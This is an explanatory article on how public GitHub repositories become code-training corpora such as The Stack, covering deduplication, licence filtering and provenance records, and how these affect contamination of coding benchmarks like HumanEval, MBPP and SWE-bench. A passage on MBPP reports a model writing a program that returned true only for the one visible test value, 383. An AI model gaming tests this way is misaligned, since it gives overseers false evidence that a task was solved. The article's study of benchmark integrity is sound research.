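# Public code corpora in language model training and the integrity of coding benchmarks

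## Code models, code benchmarks and what contamination means

Large language models, the systems behind AI coding assistants, learn to program mostly from source code that people have published on the internet. Much of that code is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Each project has a repository, a folder containing its files and the history of every change to them. Companies and researchers copy millions of repositories into a code corpus, a large collection of source files for training models. To test how well a trained model can program, they use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers.

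Benchmark problems often come from the same public sources as training data. Some benchmark builders took their problems from GitHub repositories, and many published the finished benchmark there. A model's training data can therefore include the test problems, sometimes with the answers, which researchers call contamination or data leakage. A high score may then reflect recall more than skill.

### Learning to program from public code

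Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. Nobody labels the data or explains what any program is for. The model learns to program from the way people lay out code. A Python function starts with a line that gives its name and inputs, often followed by a docstring (a short description in plain English). The code that performs the task comes next. A model that predicts well what follows a docstring can therefore write code from a description.

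OpenAI's Codex, an early code model, shows how much training on code matters. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's general GPT models further on 159 GB of Python files, collected from 54 million public repositories in May 2020. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in their test, while GPT-3, which had no such dedicated training, solved none. Later developers used larger collections, such as The Stack and the GitHub tables on Google BigQuery.

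Many models then go through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Test problems can end up in the data at this stage too, but a fine-tuning dataset is usually small enough to check. Pre-training data runs to hundreds of gigabytes or more, and many developers don't disclose it.

### From a problem to a score

A benchmark item consists of a problem statement, a reference solution and a set of tests. The model generates a program from the statement, and the evaluator runs that program on the tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output. The program counts as correct if it passes every test. Benchmark builders use the reference solution to confirm that the tests can be passed, but it is not used to mark the model's program.

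Researchers used to score programs by how closely their text resembled a reference solution, using measures such as BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. These measures work badly for code because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs generated by Codex often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

Models also generate with some randomness, so the same statement yields a different program each time. The standard measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

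$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs, drawn at random from the n, all fail. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a problem on which 50 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.25. Pass@1 is the expected share of problems solved with one attempt each. Codex's 28.8% is a pass@1 score, and its pass@10 on the same problems was 46.8%.

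A program can pass a benchmark's tests without being correct, even when there is no contamination. Evaluators usually keep the tests hidden, but the prompts for MBPP, a Google benchmark, include them, a difference that *Dr. Boot* (2025) also notes. In one MBPP problem the model has to recognise Woodall numbers, a particular integer sequence, and the visible tests contain only one of them, 383. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MBPP, reports that the model wrote a program returning true for 383 and false for everything else. Such blatant cases were rare, but when the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number with a passing solution fell from 33 to 29, which suggests that around 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.

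### Three kinds of benchmark

The quickest way to build a benchmark is to collect existing problems. For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues gathered 10,000 problems from Codeforces, Kattis and other websites where programmers practise and compete. A typical problem is to count how many substrings of a string of digits represent even numbers. For 1234 the answer is six: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. The problems range from beginners' exercises to international olympiad level, and those in the test set have an average of 21.2 tests each.

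People who solve contest problems often post their solutions on GitHub, so Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the GitHub code they used to train one of their models. They removed repositories whose keywords suggested common programming exercises, and discarded code containing functions with the same signatures (names and inputs) as the starter code in many APPS problems. The training data for GPT-Neo, another model they tested, was not filtered this way.

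Two months later the Codex team wrote its own problems, because its training data covered a large fraction of GitHub and could have included solutions to any existing set of problems. Chen and colleagues knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems alone. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the opening line of a Python function and its docstring, and has to write the rest. An easy example is `incr_list`, which must return a list with every element increased by one. The solution is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, and a single program from Codex passed with a probability of 0.9. On a harder problem, which involved decoding a string scrambled in groups of three characters, the probability was 0.005.

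Writing problems by hand avoids copying existing ones, but a new problem can still match an existing one by coincidence, and Chen and colleagues said that the method did not guarantee novelty. The protection was also temporary. They published HumanEval on GitHub in 2021, more than a year after collecting Codex's training data, and a corpus collected after publication could contain the benchmark itself.

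MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) came out the same summer. Austin and colleagues paid crowd workers to write 974 short problems, each with a solution and three tests. One problem is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (twice 37, minus one). The workers were free to consult the internet, so some solutions may have come from web pages. Austin and colleagues searched their own training data and found only 32 problems for which a single document contained more than half of the solution's lines. This result is reassuring about their models but much less informative about a model trained on GitHub, because the data they searched consisted of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, with no dedicated collection of source files.

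A third group of benchmarks tests models on repairing existing code. *QuixBugs* (Lin, Koppel and colleagues, 2017) has 40 short programs from a programming contest, each in both Java and Python, with a bug on a single line. Defects4J, from 2014, is a database of real faults in Java programs. The best known of the group, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses GitHub issues, which are users' reports of bugs or requests for features. A programmer answers an issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code.

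Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then kept only those whose fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 items. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The human-written fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution.

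In one item, a user had reported that Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation, formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model that Jimenez and colleagues examined found the right function but changed it to behave as if the setting were always on, so it failed an existing test with the setting off. In 2023 the best model in the paper's main comparison, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the items. Other researchers have since built versions of the benchmark for Java, for issues with images and for longer tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

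SWE-bench takes its tasks from real public repositories, which makes it more realistic than a set of puzzles but also more exposed to contamination. Every gold patch was public before the benchmark existed, and the corrected code normally stays in later versions of the repository.

### What counts as contamination

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, who searched a large training corpus for the contents of 83 benchmarks, give a formal definition. Let $D_{construct}$ be the data used to build the model and $D_{eval}$ the benchmark. Exact leakage occurs when the two sets share at least one sample:

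$$D_{eval} \cap D_{construct} \neq \emptyset$$

Semantic leakage occurs when some benchmark sample means the same as some training sample, even if the text differs:

$$f(a, b) = 1 \quad \text{for some } a \in D_{eval} \text{ and some } b \in D_{construct}$$

The function f compares a benchmark sample a with a training sample b and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not.

A single match satisfies either condition, so a benchmark of 500 items is contaminated in this sense whether one item leaked or all of them did. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a leakage ratio, the number of leaked items divided by the total.

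The function f is harder to apply than it looks. No program can decide in general whether two other programs do the same thing, and Zhou and colleagues relied on people to judge. Software picked out suspicious pairs, and two annotators labelled each one as unrelated, related but not duplicates, semantically equivalent, or exact copies. Exact copies could still differ in formatting and comments. Semantic equivalents might have renamed variables, a few added or deleted lines, or a different implementation of the same function. These categories resemble the ones software engineers use for code clones. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes four types. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, type 2 also in names and values, and type 3 also in some of the statements, while type 4 clones share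 only their function.

A benchmark solution is typically one function, while a training sample is typically a whole file, which may hold dozens. Read literally, the first condition would miss a perfect copy of a HumanEval solution in the middle of a long file. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, therefore compared each solution with every stretch of text of the same length in the files they searched. One of their finds was an MBPP solution that someone had commented out, which means that each line started with a mark that makes Python ignore it, though a model still trains on the text. The similarity was 91 out of 100 when they compared the raw text but 0 when they compared the programs' structure, because most of the program no longer counted as code.

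*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases of contamination by which part of a benchmark item leaked. The training data may contain only the input (for code generation, the problem statement), only the output (the solution), both in separate places, or both together as a pair. The kind of benchmark affects which case is likely. A HumanEval problem and its solution form one function, so a copy of the whole function is a pair. A contest problem's statement is on the contest website, while a GitHub repository may hold only the solution. A SWE-bench issue is in the project's issue tracker and the fix is in the source files, so a corpus of source files can contain the corrected code without the issue.

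The four cases may not inflate scores equally. In experiments with two large models, StarCoder and LLaMA, Yang and colleagues found that only paired exposure raised scores. However, they measured how similar the output's text was to the reference, not whether programs passed tests, so seeing the solution alone may still raise pass@1.

### Why code is a special case

Identical passages are much weaker evidence of copying in code than in essays. If two essays share a paragraph word for word, one writer almost certainly copied from the other, or both copied from a third. But programmers repeatedly solve the same small problems, which have a limited number of sensible solutions. The median MBPP solution is five lines long. Austin and colleagues built the dataset from scratch, but conceded that a task like reversing a string would surely appear in the training data in some form.

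One MBPP task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the reference solution tests whether the list keeps its length after Python removes the duplicates. Riddell and colleagues found a function in The Stack called `is_simple` that performs the same check on a graph and returns 1.0 or 0.0 instead of true or false. The structural similarity score was 93 out of 100, though probably nobody copied anything. Careful annotators could disagree about whether the two are semantically equivalent or merely related.

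Such matches seem harmless for functions like `incr_list`, which working programmers need all the time, because a model that has learned common functions from many examples is useful. But a high score on such items is weak evidence of how a model will do on problems whose answers are not widely available on GitHub, and many readers take a coding score as evidence of that. SWE-bench is also different because its average gold patch changes 33 lines across three functions, and two programmers are unlikely to write the same patch of that size by chance.

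Deliberate copying is also much more common in programming than in most kinds of writing. Open-source licences permit it under certain terms, and many programmers hope others will copy their code. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, traced identical files across open-source projects and found that copying is common. They regard their results as a lower bound, because the method misses files that were altered before being added to a new project. Files from popular projects were more likely to spread, but at least half of the reused files came from small and medium projects. Most of the 374 developers who answered their survey write code expecting others to reuse it. An earlier study of 4.5 million GitHub projects, cited by Hernández López and colleagues, found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files.

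Excluding a benchmark's own repository is not enough to keep the benchmark out of a training corpus, because other projects may hold copies of the same code. A match in the corpus also does not show how the code got there. Someone may have copied it from the benchmark into a project, or the other way round, or both may contain code from the same textbook.

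## How public repositories are turned into training corpora

Researchers build a code corpus by listing repositories, copying their files and applying filtering rules that discard most of what they copied. GitHub holds huge numbers of images, data files, automatically generated files and duplicates, and a model learns little from these. The filtering rules also affect which benchmark items a corpus can contain, and in how many versions.

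### The GitHub tables on BigQuery

In June 2016 GitHub and Google released tables of open-source code on BigQuery, Google's service for querying very large databases. According to GitHub's *Making open source data more available* (2016), the tables covered more than 2.8 million open-source repositories and 145 million commits (saved sets of changes). For 163 million files, GitHub included the full text of the latest revision. A researcher could therefore collect all the Python files with one query, without downloading any repositories.

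A separate project called GitHub Archive, or GH Archive, has recorded public activity on the site since 2012. GitHub said in 2017 that the project captured almost 30 million events a month, such as someone opening an issue or uploading a change. Later corpus builders used it to get lists of repository names, though it doesn't hold the repositories' files.

The CodeParrot project built an open dataset from the BigQuery tables, as its *GitHub Code Dataset* page describes. On 16 March 2022, the project ran a query that selected files by extension, such as `.py` for Python. It then removed files with very long lines and exact duplicates, ignoring differences in spaces and line breaks. The resulting dataset has 115 million files and takes up about 1 TB, of which 873 GB is code. CodeParrot gives the number of languages as 32 in one place, but the full list has 30.

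Salesforce researchers used the tables in the second of three training stages for their CodeGen models (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, *CodeGen*, 2022). The first stage used the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. The second used files in six programming languages from the BigQuery tables. The third used BigPython, a dataset of permissively licensed Python code that the team collected from GitHub in October 2021, not from BigQuery. The largest model's pass@1 on HumanEval was 14.2% after the first stage, 18.3% after the second and 29.3% after the third. Later stages also meant more training, so the type of data may not explain the whole gain.

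The tables appear to have stopped growing. In reply to a question posted in March 2024, the maintainer of GitHut, a site that tracks the popularity of programming languages, said that the BigQuery table listing each repository's languages was last updated on 27 November 2022 and listed about 3 million repositories (junluo-aspecta, 2024). The exchange didn't cover the table of file contents, but another participant wished that GitHub still sent repositories to BigQuery regularly. If the contents table stopped updating at the same time, a corpus built from these tables can't include SWE-bench itself, which came out in 2023, but it can include fixes that SWE-bench later used as reference solutions.

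### Three versions of The Stack

BigCode is a research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Its members wanted a much larger corpus that anyone could inspect, and Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) presented the first version in *The Stack*. They took the names of 220.9 million repositories from GH Archive and tried to download each one. Some owners had deleted their repositories or made them private, which left 137.4 million, nearly fifty times as many as the BigQuery tables had at their launch. These repositories held 51.8 billion files, but all except 5.3 billion were exact copies of other files.

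Kocetkov and colleagues kept only files with permissive licences, which let other people reuse code under few conditions. They left out code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require modified versions to carry the same licence, because supporters of these licences had objected to training models on such code. They found no licence for about 82% of repositories. For the 30 languages in the first release, the licence rule cut the data from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB. Later releases of version 1 had more languages and reached 6.4 TB.

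For version 2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, used Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. From its records as of 6 September 2023, they took the latest archived state of each GitHub repository's main branch (the official line of development). They also began accepting files with no licence as well as permissively licensed ones, which probably explains much of the corpus's growth to more than ten times the size of version 1. A student's repository of solved exercises with no licence file would usually have been left out of version 1 but could be included in version 2.

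In 2026 Hugging Face released version 3 of The Stack, which it built by crawling GitHub directly until 7 August 2025. The full corpus covers 224 million repositories, according to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* page, and a smaller training set has 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens. Version 2 was a list of file identifiers, and users had to fetch the text from Software Heritage, but version 3 includes the text. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a DeepLearning.AI article, points out that a crawl from 2025 also contains a substantial amount of code written with the help of AI.

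| | CodeParrot | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | BigQuery tables | Repositories cloned from GitHub | Software Heritage | Direct crawl of GitHub |
| Collection date | March 2022 | November 2021 to June 2022 | September 2023 | Up to 7 August 2025 |
| Licences | 15 open-source licences, some copyleft | Permissive | Permissive or none found | Permissive or none found |
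| Languages | 30 | 358 | 618 | 713 |
| Full size | 0.87 TB | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Without near-duplicates | Exact copies removed only | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | Same as full | About 200 billion tokens | About 550 billion tokens | About 4.9 trillion tokens |

The sizes for The Stack come from Hugging Face, whose token count for version 2 differs from that of Lozhkov and colleagues. They reported 775 billion tokens for all languages and 525 billion for a smaller set built around 17 widely used languages.

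BigCode trained SantaCoder, released in December 2022, on the Java, JavaScript and Python files in version 1, and the much larger StarCoder followed in May 2023. It trained three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on version 2. Nvidia and JetBrains have also trained models on earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. Kocetkov and colleagues list CodeGen and BLOOM, a large open model, among the models that used the BigQuery tables.

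Lozhkov and colleagues also trained StarCoder2 on GitHub issues and pull requests, which they collected separately. Version 3 has only source code and notebooks (documents that mix code, text and results), so it can include the fix for a SWE-bench task without the matching issue.

### From repository to labelled file

To build version 3, Hugging Face first listed every repository named in GH Archive and every GitHub address in a May 2025 copy of Software Heritage's records. For each one, the crawler downloaded only a snapshot of the default branch at its latest commit. The corpus therefore contains each project's code as it stood on one day in 2025, including past bug fixes but no record of what each fix changed.

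The crawler skipped most forks, which are copies of a repository that GitHub links to the original. It downloaded a fork only if at least five users had given it a star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. This rule can't exclude copies made by downloading the files and uploading them as a new project, because GitHub doesn't link them to the original.

The crawler then dropped files over 5 MB, binary files such as images and compiled programs, and shortcuts to other files. A program called go-enry tried to identify the language of each remaining file. Of the 43.9 billion files in the repositories, the crawler never captured the contents of 13.5 billion, and go-enry could not identify a language for another 14.8 billion. The corpus has the text of the remaining 36%, though Hugging Face lists the names and locations of the others.

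Identical files are easy to deduplicate. The pipeline computes each file's hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and stores one copy of the text per hash. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses copies with even trivial edits.

The pipeline assigns licences by running ScanCode, a licence-detection tool, on files with names like `LICENSE`, `COPYING` or `README`. It applies each licence it finds to all the files in the same folder and the folders below it. Suppose a project has a permissive MIT licence at the top level and a GPL licence file in the folder `src/lib`. The pipeline assigns both licences to the files in `src/lib` and excludes them because the GPL is not permissive, but it keeps the rest of the project.

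### How near-duplicate detection works

Once exact copies are removed, a corpus still contains many near-duplicates, files that differ only in a comment, a version number or a few lines. Kocetkov and colleagues tested whether removing these helps by training small models, with 350 million parameters, on permissively licensed Python files with and without near-duplicates. Each model processed 236 billion tokens. Removing near-duplicates raised pass@1 from 11.0% to 13.9% on HumanEval and from 11.6% to 15.9% on MBPP, even though it made the dataset much smaller. A likely reason is that the model spent less of its training on text it had already seen.

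The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity. A program cuts each file into n-grams, overlapping runs of n consecutive words, and treats the file as a set of them. The similarity of sets A and B is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common.

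The choice of n can greatly change the measured similarity. For example, suppose the solution to `incr_list`, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, is copied with the variable `i` renamed to `x`. Splitting the original at every character that isn't a letter or digit gives seven words: return, i, 1, for, i, in, l. Compared as sets of single words, the two lines share five of their seven distinct words, so their similarity is 0.71. Compared as sets of 5-grams, their similarity is 0, because each line has three 5-grams and all of them contain the renamed variable. In a long file, renaming one variable usually has a much smaller effect, because most n-grams don't include it.

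Comparing long files by their single words can produce false matches, because two unrelated Python programs may use much the same vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023) reports many such matches. BigCode first treated files as near-duplicates if their similarity was above 0.85. It later switched from single words to 5-grams and lowered the threshold to 0.7, which versions 2 and 3 both use.

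Comparing every pair of files for similarity would take far too long. The first release of The Stack had 317 million permissively licensed files, or about 50 quadrillion pairs. The standard solution, as *LSHBloom* (2024) notes, is to combine MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing.

MinHash replaces each file's set of n-grams with a short list of numbers called a signature. Imagine putting all possible n-grams in a random order and noting which of a file's n-grams comes first. Now do the same for a second file, using the same order. Of all the n-grams that appear in either file, each is equally likely to be the earliest. The two files have the same first n-gram exactly when the earliest one is in both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity:

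$$P[h(A) = h(B)] = J(A,B)$$

Here h(A) is the first n-gram from A in the random order. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* illustrates the method with small sets, including {a, d} and {a, c, d}. In the order b, e, a, d, c, a comes first in both sets, so they match. They fail to match only if c comes before both a and d, which happens in a third of all orders. The probability of a match is therefore 2/3, the same as the sets' Jaccard similarity.

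In practice, programs replace the shuffling with a hash function, which turns each n-gram into a number that looks random, and keep the smallest number for each file. The Stack's pipeline does this with 256 different hash functions, which gives each file a signature of 256 numbers. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the files' similarity. For a true similarity of 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 256), or about 0.03.

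Signatures make each comparison quick, but there are still too many pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and looks only at pairs that agree on every number in at least one band. If two files have similarity s, they agree on a given band with probability $s^r$. The probability that they agree on none of the bands is $(1 - s^r)^b$, so the probability that the method picks out the pair is:

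$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

As an example, take 25 bands of 10 numbers, which use 250 of the 256. For a pair with a similarity of exactly 0.7, $0.7^{10}$ is about 0.028, and the formula gives:

$$1 - (1 - 0.028)^{25} \approx 0.51$$

So the method finds such a pair only about half the time. The probability falls to 14% at similarity 0.6 and 2% at 0.5, but rises to 94% at 0.8 and over 99.9% at 0.9. Using more bands finds more near-duplicates but also produces more false matches, while longer bands have the opposite effect. One deduplication script on Hugging Face sets b and r to minimise a weighted sum of the two errors.

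The final step is to group the matching files into clusters. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three go into the same cluster, even if the similarity between A and C is well below 0.7. Deduplication can therefore remove files that aren't close copies of the one it keeps. According to Hugging Face, BigCode still got its best models by treating every file in a cluster as a duplicate. The team could deduplicate 1.4 TB of data in just under four hours, for about $15 an hour.

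Version 3 adds a check on the estimated similarity of the candidate pairs. Hugging Face says this check leaves no false positives, but that claim seems too strong because the estimate has some error. The documentation puts the check before clustering in one passage and after it in another. If the check comes first, a chain of genuine matches can still put two rather different files in the same cluster.

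Based on the sizes in the table, near-duplicate removal cut version 1 by 55% and version 2 by 52%, but version 3 by only 13%. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug made version 2 discard more files than intended. The bug probably doesn't fully explain the drop, since version 1 lost a similar share. The new check and the rule against unpopular forks may also have contributed.

### Choosing which copy to keep

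For each cluster, the training set of version 3 keeps the file from the repository with the most stars. Ties go to the repository with more forks, then to one with a permissive licence, then to the one created earliest. Lozhkov and colleagues used a similar rule for version 2, with the date of the latest commit as the tiebreaker. Popularity is a reasonable guide to quality, but it doesn't identify the original, so if a famous project copied a file from an obscure one, the famous project's copy is kept.

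The rule can also determine whether a corpus contains a bug or its fix. Suppose an obscure project has an old copy of a file from Sphinx, the documentation tool from the SWE-bench example, and Sphinx has since fixed a bug in the file. Each version has 2,000 distinct 5-grams, and the fix replaced 20 consecutive words, which changed 24 of those 5-grams. The two versions share 1,976 of their combined 2,024 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.98, so they almost certainly end up in the same cluster. Sphinx has more stars, so the training set keeps the corrected version.

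Near-duplicate removal reduces the number of times a model sees a benchmark item, but it isn't designed to remove the item entirely, since it keeps one file from each cluster. It also compares whole files, so it misses a short solution inside a long program. If someone pastes a function with 50 distinct 5-grams into a file that then has 2,000, their similarity is 50/2,000, or 0.025. Removing benchmark items requires a separate search, which Hugging Face does not list among the steps for version 3.

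### Filtering and removing personal data

Quality filters are applied after near-duplicates are removed. Together with limits on the largest languages, they cut far more of version 3 than near-duplicate removal did. The resulting training set has 15.9 TB of code, 16% of what remained after near-duplicate removal. The filters drop files with less than 25% alphabetic characters, files of ordinary code with an average line length above 100 characters or any line above 1,000, and files marked as program-generated in their first five lines. HTML pages are kept only if they have at least 100 characters of visible text and that text makes up at least 20% of the file.

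These rules filter out files that appear to be machine-generated or to contain stored data, so handwritten code usually passes, including solutions to benchmark problems. Whether a benchmark passes can depend more on its file format than its content. The rules limit files in several data formats, including JSON, to 512 lines, which could exclude a benchmark published as one long JSON file. The same problems saved as separate Python files would probably pass.

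A model called StarPII then searches the text for names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses, and the pipeline replaces those it finds with placeholders. StarPII can miss some. Developers can also ask for their repositories to be left out, but few had done so before StarCoder2 was trained. Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories from its training data at the request of 91 users and organisations.

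Finally, the pipeline groups the remaining files by repository, so that a model can learn how the parts of a project fit together. Researchers who want to process the files differently can use the full corpus, which keeps the near-duplicates and gives each file's cluster number. It still excludes files with non-permissive licences, and Hugging Face has not removed personal data from it.

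## What is recorded about the origin of training code, and where the record breaks

To check whether a model's training data contained the solution to a benchmark problem it solved, a researcher has to find out which files the model trained on, and ideally who wrote each one and when. Programmers' tools record most of this information, but corpus builders keep only part of it, and most model developers publish very little.

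### What a corpus records about each file

The Stack v3 has one entry per repository. The entry for a small calculator project, for instance, gives the project's name and numeric ID on GitHub, its creation date in July 2017 and the commit that the crawler copied. Hugging Face also lists each file's path, language, detected licences and modification time. GitHub normally stamps every file in a downloaded snapshot with the date of the latest commit, so a file unchanged since 2016 can have a modification time from 2024.

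Version 3 has no field for a file's author. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, records an author for every commit, but version 3 leaves out the commit history, so a researcher has to look it up on GitHub, if the repository still exists.

Each file also has the content hash that the pipeline used to find exact copies. A match shows that two files are identical but not which came first, because the hash doesn't depend on any date or author.

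Version 2 used identifiers from Software Heritage, the source code archive. The archive computes them from the software with cryptographic hashes, as *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019) explains. They now have an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670:2025, which *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) cites. A folder's identifier depends on those of the files inside it, and a commit's depends on the folder's, so a single identifier can specify every file in a project.

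Versions 2 and 3 appear to calculate file hashes differently. Version 2 follows Git, which puts the word "blob" and the file's size in front of the contents before hashing. Hugging Face describes the identifier in version 3 as a hash of the contents alone. A file containing only the word "hello" and a line break gets a hash starting with ce013625 by Git's method and f572d396 when only the contents are hashed. To check whether a file from version 2 is also in version 3, a researcher has to recalculate the hashes from the text instead of comparing the two lists of identifiers.

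Most entries in version 2's licence field are estimates from licence-detection software, because Lozhkov and colleagues found no licence information in GH Archive for 96.93% of the repositories. Mistakes in these labels can spread to later datasets such as Common Pile's *Stack V2*, which selects openly licensed code using the licences detected for version 2.

### How copying hides a file's origin

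When several repositories contain the same file, a corpus often lists only one of them. BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* gives two accounts of how BigCode chose which to list in version 1. The text says it listed the first in alphabetical order, while the data fields name the repositories with the most stars, the most forks and the most issues. Neither rule identifies the repository where the file originated. BigCode also accepted a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence, so a file copied from a GPL project into an MIT-licensed one could enter the corpus under the MIT licence.

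In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how often the listed repository differs from the original. They looked up the hashes of 583 million distinct file versions from The Stack v2 in World of Code, a research archive of the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. For each file version, they found every project that had ever contained it and treated the project with the earliest commit as its origin.

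About 15% of the file versions had appeared in more than one project. For 67% of these, or 61 million file versions (a tenth of the total), version 2 listed a project other than the origin. Jahanshahi and Mockus call these origins misidentified, which is a little harsh, since the listed projects did contain the files and BigCode's preference for popular repositories would produce many such mismatches by design. In 2.9 million cases, though, the original project had a restrictive licence of a kind BigCode had meant to exclude.

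The earliest commit isn't always the origin of the code. Programmers can set a commit's date to whatever they like, and code may have been in a textbook or a private project before anyone put it in a public repository. Software Heritage records when and where its crawler found each file. Those dates are harder to fake, but the crawler may reach a file years after it first appeared.

For benchmarks, the date of a copy often matters more than its licence. Suppose a file in a corpus matches a HumanEval solution. If its earliest commit is from 2019, nobody copied it from HumanEval, which came out in 2021. A model might still learn the answer from the file, but excluding copies of the benchmark would not have kept it out. If the corpus lists only a copy from 2023, a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the solution came from HumanEval.

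The full corpus of version 3 is better in this respect, because Hugging Face lists every repository in it that contains a given file. It also gives each repository's creation date, but the oldest repository may not have had the file first. A project that began in 2015 could have copied the file in 2022 from a project that began in 2020. Many projects also keep copies of other people's libraries, called vendored code, in their own folders. Version 3 flags files that look vendored but doesn't identify the library they came from.

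All these records describe whole files, so they miss a function that someone pasted into a different file. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) indexed 341 million functions, methods and classes from Stack-Edu, an educational subset of The Stack v2. It removed every name and value from each one and hashed the remaining grammatical structure, so a function `get_x` that returns `self.x` matches a function `get_y` that returns `o.y`.

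A shared structure is poor evidence that code was copied. Excluding the shortest definitions, 34% of those in Java had a structure that occurred more than 100 times, compared with 4% in C. In a sample of Python and JavaScript files, only 27% of definitions with such a repeated structure were identical character for character. Pennino and colleagues inspected 60 pairs whose text differed, and all were routine code such as constructors, which set up new objects.

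### Outdated versions

Copied files also tend to go out of date, often keeping bugs that the original project has fixed. In a random sample of file versions from The Stack v2, Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 17% had a newer version in some public project. Of those, 17% had an update whose commit message contained words such as "fix" or "bug". They checked 20 of these commits by hand, and three were not clearly bug fixes, so the true share may be somewhat lower. They also found 19,944 file versions with a known security flaw that had since been fixed in the smallest training set based on The Stack v2.

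Another 58% of the sample had no earlier or later version. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people use this code, since the first version of a heavily used program rarely works perfectly. They have no direct evidence for this, and a correct solution to a programming exercise wouldn't need a second version.

For benchmarks like SWE-bench, finding a project's file in a corpus doesn't establish that the fix is there too, because the copy may predate the fix. If the commit recorded for the repository comes after the fix, the snapshot normally contains the corrected code, unless the project rewrote it in between.

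### Why a corpus can be hard to rebuild

A corpus can change after release because developers ask for their code to be removed. According to BigCode's *Datasets* page, version 1.1 of The Stack took account of requests received by 15 November 2022, and version 1.2 took account of those received by 9 February 2023. Version 1.1 also dropped three licences. BigCode requires users to switch to the newest permitted version so that removals take effect everywhere.

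This rule protects developers but makes it harder to audit older models. Suppose version 1.0 included a repository with a benchmark solution, someone trained a model on that version, and the owner then had the repository removed. A researcher who searches version 1.2 would not find the solution, even though the model was trained on it. Such cases are probably rare, since opt-outs removed only 22,066 source files from a dataset of hundreds of millions before BigCode trained StarCoder2.

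Removing a repository also leaves behind any copies of its code in other people's projects. Roberto Di Cosmo, the director of Software Heritage, says opt-outs are complex because it can be hard to establish who owns a piece of code (Di Cosmo, in *Open Code LLMs and Software Heritage*). BigCode's stewards have kept the 102 TB of raw data behind version 1, partly to trace where code came from, but nobody else has access to the data, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice.

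Version 2 contains identifiers but no code, which is a practical problem for users. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) mentions that they have to accept terms set by Software Heritage and Inria, the French research institute that helped found it. They then download the files one at a time, which some have complained about on Hugging Face's forum.

Almost all of the files themselves are still available, however. Pennino and colleagues tried to download 52.1 million of them and found only 84 unavailable, about one in 620,000. Downloading and analysing the files took 7.1 hours on a 128-core machine. They suggest that anyone who selects part of a corpus should publish a manifest, a small file containing the selection rule, the software versions, the list of identifiers and a checksum. Other researchers could then rebuild the same subset and use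 the checksum to detect any change to the list.

The exact text used to train StarCoder2 is harder to recover. Hugging Face explained on its forum that the training program put each repository's files in random order and added the repository's name and the file paths only about half the time. BigCode had also replaced personal data in the files. Hugging Face promised to release the redacted text "soon", and a user later asked when it would arrive. These differences are minor for a contamination check, since a benchmark solution usually fits inside one file and rarely contains personal data.

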